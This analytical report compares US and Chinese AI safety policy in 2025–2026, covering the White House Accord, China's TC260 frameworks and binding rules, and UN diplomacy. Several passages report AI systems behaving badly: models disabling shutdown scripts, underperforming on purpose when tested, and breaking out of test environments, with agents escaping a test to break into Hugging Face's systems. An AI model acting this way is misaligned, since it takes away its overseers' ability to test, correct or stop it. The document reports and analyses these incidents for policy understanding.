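Other critics doubt that voluntary testing can be independent. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argued that safety claims still relied entirely on tests that companies ran themselves or bought from evaluators they had chosen. This is an overstatement, because CAISI had agreements to test models before release. But companies could decline to sign them, and by that autumn CAISI had stopped publishing its results.

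### Voluntary testing and the White House Accord

In 2026 the administration moved closer to testing models before their release, but still did not make testing mandatory. Trump had planned to sign an order on the subject on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, wrote that Trump had reportedly heard from Sacks, who had by then left his post, and other technology leaders. The version he signed on 2 June was narrower and did not require licensing.

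The order was a response to models that can find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them with little human help, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). The National Security Agency would use classified benchmarks to decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The partners would include operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers found them.

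The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called this the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. That is true of the NSA's classified benchmarks, but CAISI's unclassified agreements came earlier. Secrecy also puts developers at a disadvantage. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out that the government would share its results only "as appropriate" and that a company would have few ways to challenge its model's classification.

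Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill later that month to put CAISI into law. The bill would make it harder for a future commerce secretary to rename or close the centre by announcement, as Lutnick had done with its predecessor.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. They promised four layers of control:

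1. Each company will monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board will oversee the work and receive the reports.

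The Accord is not a law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the Accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies agreed that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, while leading executives were urging caution. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

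The June framework covers government tests and the Accord covers companies' own controls, so a company could take part in both, though Crowell & Moring's lawyers thought the White House had gone "in the other direction" from its June order. The lawyers also noted that Biden had negotiated voluntary safety commitments with similar companies in 2023. Trump had therefore returned to a method Biden used before turning to an executive order.

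The Accord's content had also moved back towards safety. An AI system that breaks into a computer network without being told to is a case of lost control, even if no hostile actor is involved. In June 2025 the Commerce Department had limited CAISI's focus to "demonstrable" risks. By September 2026 this risk had become demonstrable, after what Crowell & Moring called "agent-enabled cyber breaches". Trump signed a text in which companies promised to "improve the safety of their systems" nineteen months after Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

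In another order that day, he changed the vocabulary again, telling the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The centre did not become more independent after it was renamed. In November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House. A Spanish version, América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.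 Two former officials, speaking anonymously, called the reporting arrangement informal. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

The centre was still doing some work. In October Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a benchmark it had developed with CAISSI. It contains 600 chemistry questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The best models answered roughly two-thirds correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a dangerous use. Scale was reporting on its own test, but the results suggest that developers'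 safeguards need outside scrutiny.

Other parts of the government took up AI that autumn, with national security still prominent. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The Justice Department formed its own task force to act against misuse of AI by foreign states and criminals, and to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

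On 3 December officials met the Accord's signatories and set its first deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they agreed to have minimum internal standards in place and to aim for a first board review. The auditors will report to a committee of each company's own board, and none of the Accord's four layers requires a company to publish what they find.

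## What does the Chinese government mean by AI safety?

While the Trump administration was removing the word "safety" from its documents, Chinese officials were using it more often. They put it in proposals to other governments, in rules for Chinese companies and in a framework of AI risks that they revise every September. The proposals are mostly about access to the technology, and the binding rules are mostly about AI-generated content. Officials write about weapons and the loss of human control mainly in the framework, which is voluntary.

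### What China proposes to other governments

Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries in China's programme to build and finance infrastructure abroad. A few days later China's ambassador to the UN sent the text to the Secretary-General (*Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). Washington tightened its chip controls the same month.

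The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains safety proposals similar to those in the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed two weeks later. In the initiative, China asked other governments to test AI according to its level of risk, keep it from terrorists and criminal gangs, and be prudent about military uses. It asked developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

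The Initiative also contains political demands that are not in the Bletchley text. It says that companies selling AI abroad should respect the buying country's sovereignty and obey its laws, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". Most governments would like protection from foreign disinformation, but Beijing could also invoke this clause against an American chatbot that gave Chinese users a critical account of one-party rule.

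On trade, Xi's government opposed "drawing ideological lines", forming exclusive groups and disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures", a Chinese term for sanctions and export controls. Sixteen months later, when Guo replied to Vance's speech, he was restating an established position.

Premier Li Qiang announced a longer document, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own plan. The American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) describes the Chinese plan as a set of practical steps to carry out the 2023 Initiative. The table sorts the Chinese plan's 13 points by main subject, though some touch on more than one.

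| Main subject | Points | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Developing AI and spreading its use | 1–6, 9, 12 | Innovation, computing infrastructure, open-source communities, shared data, AI in public services, training for developing countries |
| Energy and environment | 7 | Efficiency standards, low-power chips |
| Standards and institutions | 8, 11, 13 | International standards bodies, the UN as "main channel", dialogue among companies and researchers |
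| Safety | 10 | Risk assessment, testing, emergency response |

Eight of the 13 points in China's Global AI Governance Action Plan are about development or access. Point 10 asks governments to assess risks in good time, sort them by type and severity, build a system for testing AI, and share information about threats. It also calls for better protection of training data, more research on interpretability and a way of tracing misuse. It sets no thresholds or deadlines.

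The Chinese document mentioned "controllability" as a general principle but did not discuss weapons, cyber-attacks or AI that escapes human control. The White House plan warned about weapons and cyber-attacks, so from these documents alone the American government seems more specific about catastrophe.

The difference in audience probably explains much of this. The White House was instructing its own agencies, while Li was addressing foreign governments, many of which have little AI of their own and want more. In its *Special Edition* on the conference, Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore that publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China, found it unclear how anyone would implement the Chinese plan. On the same day the Chinese government proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation, which it founded a year later as WAICO.

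Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?* notes that the Chinese drafters did not name the United States or any other country. They also dropped the 2023 attack on coercive measures and asked governments to "reduce and remove technology barriers". They wanted "non-sensitive" technology to flow openly, which implies that governments may hold back sensitive technology. American officials defend the chip controls on the same ground, so the disagreement is partly about which technologies count as sensitive.

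The plan lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles and repeats it in the point on the UN. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, Konstantinos Komaitis argued that Beijing uses "sovereignty" to mean state control. His colleague Iria Puyosa thought the principle would appeal to African countries and others that want control over their own data, although digital-rights groups in Africa and Latin America often oppose rules influenced by China's. Both could be right, because a ministry can cite sovereignty to avoid depending on a foreign cloud company or to block a foreign news site. The plan's only safeguard against the second use is a reference to international law. Unlike the Paris statement that China had signed in February, it does not mention human rights.

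### What Chinese rules require

The Chinese government's domestic approach to AI safety began with regulating content. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, issued in 2023, require services open to the public to uphold "core socialist values", the Party's official list of civic virtues. The measures also cover areas such as personal data and intellectual property. Companies delayed their chatbots for months that year while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, finished the measures, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters. Several major products came out after the measures took effect that August.

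TC260's 2024 requirements give an idea of how a company tests a model before registering it. Human reviewers had to check a sample of at least 1,000 answers and find at least 90% acceptable. The company also needed at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of those sampled. It needed at least 500 more that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history, and the model could refuse no more than 5% of those sampled. This last limit stopped a company from passing with a model that avoided politics altogether.

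Eight of the 31 risks in the requirements are classed as violations of core socialist values. TC260 set no pass mark for its clause on AI that deceives people or copies itself, so a developer could calculate whether its model was politically acceptable but had no equivalent figure for these dangers.

The government later added labelling rules. Since September 2025, online services have had to put a visible or audible label on AI-made text, images, sound and video, and a hidden one in the file's data. The hidden label helps platforms recognise the material after someone reposts it. The rules serve an ordinary safety purpose by making fraud and fake news easier to spot, and they also help a government that wants to trace information.

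China had no general AI law by autumn 2026. The 2025 legislative plans did not prioritize one, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, and lawmakers instead added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. *AI Safety in China* called the clause mainly a policy signal because it created no new duties for developers. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in 2026 that China was speeding up research on broader legislation, according to NDTV's *Explained*. By October, legal experts had published their own drafts.

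The government has come closest to a binding rule on frontier risks with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In a policy issued in May 2026, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk. Outlook India reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Users should know what an agent has decided by itself and keep the final decision. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said would be the world's first.

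| Measure | Standing in autumn 2026 | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding | Content, personal data, intellectual property |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Binding | Identifying AI-made material |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | In force, with no new duties for developers | Support for AI development and safety |
| Policy on AI agents (2026) | Issued by three agencies | Agents that act improperly |
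| National standard on agent safety | In drafting; mandatory once issued | Agents that act improperly |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Voluntary | Nearly every AI risk, including loss of control |

### The yearly framework

TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The framework said nobody could rule out that a future AI would obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

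TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, under the guidance of the CAC. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in it. They found three subjects that the drafters had treated in much more depth than the year before:

- Open-weight models. A defect in a base model can spread to every product that someone builds on it, and criminals can more easily train malicious versions.
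- Work and society. AI may sharply reduce demand for traditional labour, and people who rely on it may lose the ability to learn and create independently.
- Catastrophe. Terrorists may obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and AI may escape human control.

The remedies were less developed. The drafters advised companies to leave sensitive material on weapons out of training data, and proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Leaving out the material could make a model less useful to someone trying to make a weapon, but the drafters recognised that a model connected to the internet may find the same facts there. An emergency switch works only if the system cannot prevent someone from using it. For open-weight models, the drafters asked for stronger assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

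Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework was mainly for Chinese readers. Its sponsors provided an English translation but released the framework at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks by a system's intelligence, use and scale. This quick follow-up suggests that the framework is not only diplomacy.

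TC260 has since expanded that work. By May 2026, its new working group on AI safety had met with representatives of more than 200 organisations to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

The Chinese text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and that its speed and direction may exceed human control. The framework replaced version 2.0 on 14 September 2026, about ten days before Xi met Trump in Washington. It calls for work on common norms for catastrophic risks. It also describes incidents reported by the industry, in which some models disabled the script meant to shut them down, while others performed worse on purpose once they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems.

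That last case fits what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Chinese drafters were therefore working from much the same evidence as American researchers.

The framework remains voluntary, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use it as a benchmark. A Chinese company would be unwise to ignore a benchmark its regulator sponsored, so the framework may put more pressure on companies than the American plan does, depending on how regulators use it.

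TC260's stated priorities are close to Vance's. TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), and makes preventing risks the starting point and purpose of governance. It also wants "sandboxes", in which companies can try new products under supervision with some tolerance for mistakes.

Among the risks that arise from AI systems themselves, TC260 lists certain countries' use of export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and tools. A lack of chips could stop a hospital's AI service, but the cause would be trade policy, not a fault in the AI. The word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", makes it easier to put supply cutoffs and AI faults in one list. Beijing accuses Washington of defining national security too broadly, but its own standards body defines "safety" broadly enough to include Washington's trade policy.

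### A network instead of an institute

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched an AI safety network instead of a government institute like the British and American ones. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, was asked there why China had no AI safety institute. According to Tsinghua CISS, she replied that the network had government support and was equivalent to such an institute. She said several ministries, institutions and companies in China already worked on safety, and a network let all of them take part, share knowledge and talk to foreigners.

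The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) puts safety first in its English name but development first in its Chinese one. *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), the Chinese version of Fu Ying's remarks from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, calls it the "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". "Development and security" is a standard pairing in Chinese official language, so the Chinese order is unremarkable in itself. The English order suits an organisation that wants foreign safety institutes to accept it as a counterpart.

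Fu said that people in China thought about AI risk on two levels. The first was the use of AI in areas such as finance and medicine, where problems had already appeared and the government was regulating. The second was the technology's future development, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks. She added geopolitical interference as a third level, and blamed American efforts to block China's technological progress for damaging cooperation. In 2026, TC260 similarly listed export controls as a safety risk.

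She also recalled a 2019 meeting in Beijing with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. She had told them that humanity could keep AI under control if the two countries cooperated, but that the machines were more likely to win if countries used AI against each other. Many American researchers would agree. The argument is convenient for Beijing, since cooperation would presumably begin with Washington relaxing its controls.

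In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) called the creation of the CnAISDA network a pivotal moment for frontier AI governance in China, but saw substantial obstacles at home. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes China's other efforts on catastrophic risk as "zygotic", or barely begun, and CnAISDA as the possible start of something larger.

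It has mostly organised meetings. In July 2025 it hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety. A year later it held a closed workshop for more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants, described in Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who opened the workshop, named the main risks as misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion", the weakening of people's own thinking.

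Researchers from Tsinghua University presented safety benchmarks there, and one from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for grading how well an organisation manages AI safety. Both were the work of member institutions. The institute's account mentions no model tests by CnAISDA itself, though testing models is a main job of the British and American institutes. Fu's claim of equivalence is fair for diplomacy, but the record does not support it for testing.

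### Extreme risks or political control?

Some analysts see the frameworks as evidence that Beijing takes catastrophic risk seriously. Others think that in Chinese politics "safety" still mainly means controlling information and keeping the Party stable.

Statements by senior officials support the first view. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi repeated that AI should "always remain under human control". On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. An expert report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, described risks to "even human survival", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently.

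Concordia AI reported that a state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other American executives called for slower AI development. A China Daily editorial described their appeal as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Guo warned against "fearmongering". The next day he called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

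These statements are compatible, since a government can believe that AI might escape control and still suspect that a slowdown proposed by the leading companies would preserve their lead. But that suspicion gives it a reason not to slow down. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks", according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

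Chinese companies' own conduct is mixed. By early 2025, seventeen had endorsed a set of voluntary safety commitments. Singer saw a "surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in both countries, China Media Project reported. DeepSeek's founder co-wrote a 2026 paper warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on the use of Moonshot's Kimi for cyber-attacks.

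Test results are less encouraging. Concordia AI reported that most of the coding models in one set of tests lacked safeguards against misuse for cyber-attacks. In its own monitoring of frontier models, it found in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen "severalfold". That month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the limits of a British testing environment. These findings don't show that Chinese models are worse than American ones, and OpenAI's agents did far more damage at Hugging Face than Kimi K3 did in its test.

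The government has also been building up its capacity to test for these dangers. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks in 2026. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes Chinese companies taking part by invitation, so Beijing, like Washington, relies on companies to volunteer for tests of extreme risks.

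The main evidence for the second view is what China's rules require. Sheehan and Singer write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. They do not expect the new attention to weapons and loss of control to change this. China Media Project argues that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies, because the Party's political goals limit what companies and scientists can do.

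Even the 2026 framework, which warns about self-improving AI, includes political concerns. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean analysis, finds that TC260 listed threats to the state's ideological security and "cognitive warfare" alongside the catastrophic dangers that worry American legislators. The US government's test for "ideological bias" covers only models it buys, while China's rules apply to every chatbot offered to the public.

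The two views are more compatible than their supporters tend to admit. Sheehan and Singer observe that the Party fears AI might escape human control, "and therefore the party's". A government that controls what its citizens read has its own reasons to oppose AI that disobeys instructions. This motive affects which dangers receive attention first, though it does not make the concern about catastrophe insincere.

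Beijing's concern about content has been strong enough to hold back a whole class of AI products, but its concern about weapons and loss of control has not. In 2023 the CAC kept chatbots off the market for months until its content measures were ready. Since early 2026 Beijing has pushed to put AI into every industry. The mandatory standard on agents could make loss of control a reason to hold products back if its drafters set pass marks on whether agents escape a test or resist shutdown, as TC260 did in 2024 for questions about politics.

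## Who should set the rules: the United Nations, new bodies or national governments?

The Chinese government wants common rules for AI and wants the United Nations to lead the work on them. The Trump administration rejects both ideas. After the Paris summit, the two governments continued this argument at the UN in New York and at another AI summit in New Delhi. By the summer of 2026, each was also recruiting members for its own group of countries.

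The American position broke with the policies of both Biden and Trump's first term. During that first term the United States endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and helped to found the Global Partnership on AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Biden's officials then backed the Bletchley Declaration, a UN resolution and a Council of Europe treaty on AI. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a Security Council meeting on AI in December 2024. At that meeting Kariuki, speaking for Britain, thanked the United States for its "international leadership" in AI governance, according to *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*.

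### The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue

In September 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General recommended a scientific panel on AI, similar to those that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular meeting of governments that would draw on the panel's work. World leaders promised both that month in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations over the details, and the General Assembly created the two bodies by consensus in August 2025. The Trump administration, then seven months into its term, did not force a vote.

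The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who do not represent their governments. They review existing research and report each year on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The UN General Assembly asked them to inform policy without prescribing it.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups. CSIS lists its subjects as the safe development of AI, the lack of AI capacity in poorer countries, social and economic effects, and the "interoperability" of national rules. Rules are interoperable when they are compatible enough that a company can satisfy several countries with much the same work. The UN General Assembly excluded military uses of AI from the Dialogue.

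Neither body can make or enforce a rule, but governments still argued over who would control the panel. CSIS reports that many Western states wanted independent experts chosen on merit, while many developing countries insisted that states should help shape the panel because they did not want to live under norms written by others. But a government with influence over a scientific panel can use that influence to keep out unwelcome findings, and CSIS asked how non-democratic states would behave. CSIS described the outcome as the "minimum common denominator".

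In February 2026 the Assembly approved the 40 experts nominated by Secretary-General António Guterres by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. Six months earlier the United States had let the Assembly create the panel by consensus, but the vote is better evidence of the American position.

The Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, and the Assembly has planned another session for 2027. CSIS had predicted that Washington's hostility would make the Dialogue much less relevant in the near term, because the country leading in AI would be absent. Brookings reported that the United States did take part, but at working level, where officials can listen and object but rarely commit their government to anything.

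### Two speeches at the Security Council

On 24 September 2025, the day before the UN formally launched the Dialogue, the Security Council held an open debate on AI, chaired by President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea. One of the experts who opened the meeting was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, a research review by more than 100 specialists. He told the Council that scientists still do not know how to build AI that will always follow instructions, and that governments which distrust each other would need technical ways to verify any agreement on AI.

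Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, spoke later in the meeting, immediately before Kratsios. Neither named the other's country. The table gives their positions on four subjects. Its quotations come from the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript that is not the official record.

| Subject | Ma Zhaoxu | Michael Kratsios |
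|---|---|---|
| UN authority | The UN should play "a central role", and the Security Council's part is "indispensable" | International bodies should not control AI; the future depends on citizens, statesmen and sovereign nations |
| Existential risk | AI must stay under human control; its misuse by armed forces "may lead to disasters" | "So-called existential risk" is an ideological fixation that endangers progress |
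| Trade barriers | Countries should reject decoupling, cut supply chains and "artificially imposed technological barriers" | America will sell full-stack packages to allies and partners; he did not mention chip controls |
| Surveillance | He did not mention it, but called for respect for "human dignity, rights and interests" | Improper use of AI can reinforce "systems of political control and social engineering" |

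Kratsios's most quoted sentence exists in two versions. In the transcript and the UN press office's summary, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity*, he rejects "centralized control in global governance of AI". CSIS and Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, quote him as rejecting "centralized control and global governance". The first wording leaves room for global governance without a central authority, while the second rejects global governance altogether. His remarks in New Delhi five months later fit the second, broader meaning.

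His reasons were that broad over-regulation concentrates power, slows innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". The last is his most serious point, since a global regulator would include authoritarian governments, which could use its powers against critics abroad. But that argument applies to a regulator, whereas the UN had just created a panel of scientists and an annual meeting.

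Kratsios instead wanted American AI to become the "global gold standard", with other countries building their systems on it. CSIS describes this as setting standards in practice through the spread of American technology. Countries could refuse to buy the package, but those that bought it would also adopt many rules written by American companies and officials, without having a vote on them.

Ma asked for norms and standards "based on broad consensus". CSIS argues that this would dilute American influence. It would also protect China's influence, because Beijing could use a consensus requirement to hold up any rule it disliked, such as a limit on political censorship.

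Even China's friends did not generally share its support for a strong Security Council role. The Russian representative could not see how the general topic of AI fitted the Council's mandate to maintain peace, and complained that Western states were over-represented there. So the United States and Russia both doubted, for different reasons, that the Council should govern AI, and as permanent members either could veto a binding measure.

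Both speakers appealed to sovereignty. Kratsios contrasted "the independence and sovereignty of nations" with bureaucratic management, and offered partners help with "sovereign AI ecosystems" that would run on American technology. For Beijing, sovereignty means that each government decides how to develop and regulate technology at home, a principle that a country could also cite to reject Chinese technology. In July 2026 China sent a UN meeting a position paper on "digital sovereignty", according to ChinaTechNews's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

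Neither speech fully described its government's policy on existential risk. The action plan that Kratsios had helped write two months earlier recommended research into related dangers. He may have objected less to the research than to using extreme risks to justify international rules. Ma sounded more cautious but was not much more specific. His one clear example of AI acting without people was lethal autonomous weapons, although TC260's framework, published nine days earlier, also covered AI escaping human control.

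Criticising trade barriers, Ma told governments to stop "erecting high fences around a small yard", a phrase that Jake Sullivan, Biden's security adviser, had used for strict American controls on a narrow set of technologies. Ma also repeated the complaint about overstretching national security. His ministry's summary, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), omits both remarks and keeps only a line against "unilateralism and protectionism". It also changes the UN's "central role" to the "main channel", the wording in China's July 2025 action plan.

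Kratsios was milder about surveillance than Vance had been in Paris. He promised that AI in American national security work would meet the highest standards of privacy and civil liberties in American law. That promise does not cover a foreign police force that buys American AI under the export programme he was promoting. Ma did not mention surveillance, but he spoke before Kratsios and so was not refusing to answer him.

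### How other governments responded

CSIS wrote that the United States was alone in pushing back against multilateral AI governance that week. Many other speakers wanted more of it, and several African ministers gave reasons drawn from their own history rather than from either superpower's case. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, said that Africa had suffered from earlier inventions, including the ships that carried slaves and gunpowder. He wanted a global framework to limit the harm when "a few countries and private companies" hold so much power.

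Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that Africa had 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data. He said that about 38% of the continent had internet coverage, compared with a world average above 68%. He refused to see Africa become a "lab rat" for new technologies, especially military ones. President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud of Somalia warned of "digital colonialism", in which outsiders hold the technology and the data.

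These three complaints could apply to China as well as America. A ministry that relied on Chinese cameras and cloud servers would also have its data and technology under foreign control. But Beijing had an advantage because it supported the UN role these governments wanted. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, came closest to China's position. He praised the Chinese-led resolution of 2024 as a landmark, said governance must rest on the UN's legitimacy and predicted that attempts to "monopolize strategic advantage" would fail.

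European speakers mostly supported international rules while sharing some of Washington's fears. Denmark's representative backed a "cohesive global framework". Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis of Greece said the UN had a historic responsibility, but also that "malign actors" were racing ahead and democracies had to invest in defensive AI. President Karol Nawrocki of Poland thought the Council could lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict, and accused Russia of cyber-attacks on his country.

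Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement, but it did not do so here. Lammy, speaking as Britain's deputy prime minister in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, welcomed the Secretary-General's report on military AI and called for new safeguards under international law. The next day, Spanish prime minister Pedro Sánchez gave the clearest European answer to Kratsios. He called the UN "the legitimate and inclusive forum" for reaching agreement, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

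Sánchez's argument rests on legitimacy, and the best objection to it is that the UN moves slowly. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* observed that many of the UN's procedures date from the era of telegrams, while AI changes faster than diplomats can agree. For example, the advisory body proposed the panel in September 2024, but the Assembly did not appoint the panel's members until February 2026. In that time, developers released several generations of models.

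The United States was absent from the launch of the Global Dialogue on 25 September, but Microsoft and Meta spoke. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, talked about closing the gap in AI capacity between countries, while Meta urged other governments to follow the White House's action plan. The Chinese delegate warned that AI governance should not become a "game of the club of wealthy nations". CSIS suggested that the American companies had commercial reasons to attend, such as building trust and finding customers, so their presence does not mean they accepted UN rules.

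### The New Delhi Declaration

India hosted the next AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Kratsios led the American delegation and told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States and China then both endorsed the summit's declaration. India counted 88 endorsements from countries and international organisations on 21 February, and more followed over the next few days, so later reports give higher numbers.

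The wording allowed both to agree. The drafters organised the declaration around seven subjects, including access to AI resources, science, skills and energy efficiency. They presented its initiatives as voluntary and described a charter on spreading access to AI as "voluntary and non-binding". On risk, they called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and included "industry-led voluntary measures". Kratsios had objected to control by international bodies, and a voluntary text gave them none, so he could reject global governance and still approve the declaration without contradicting himself.

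The American-led UN resolution of 2024 had called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. Leaving out "safe" suited the Trump administration, which had removed "safety" from the name of its own AI institute. Chinese negotiators probably gave up little, because *anquan* means both "safe" and "secure". Beijing also gained support for wider access to AI and for respecting national sovereignty, both long-standing Chinese themes.

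The Paris signatories had committed to starting the UN's dialogue and panel, which gave their text some connection to an institution. The New Delhi declaration won more support because it asked less of its signatories. It shows that Washington would join a large international statement on AI that included China, as long as every government was free to ignore it.

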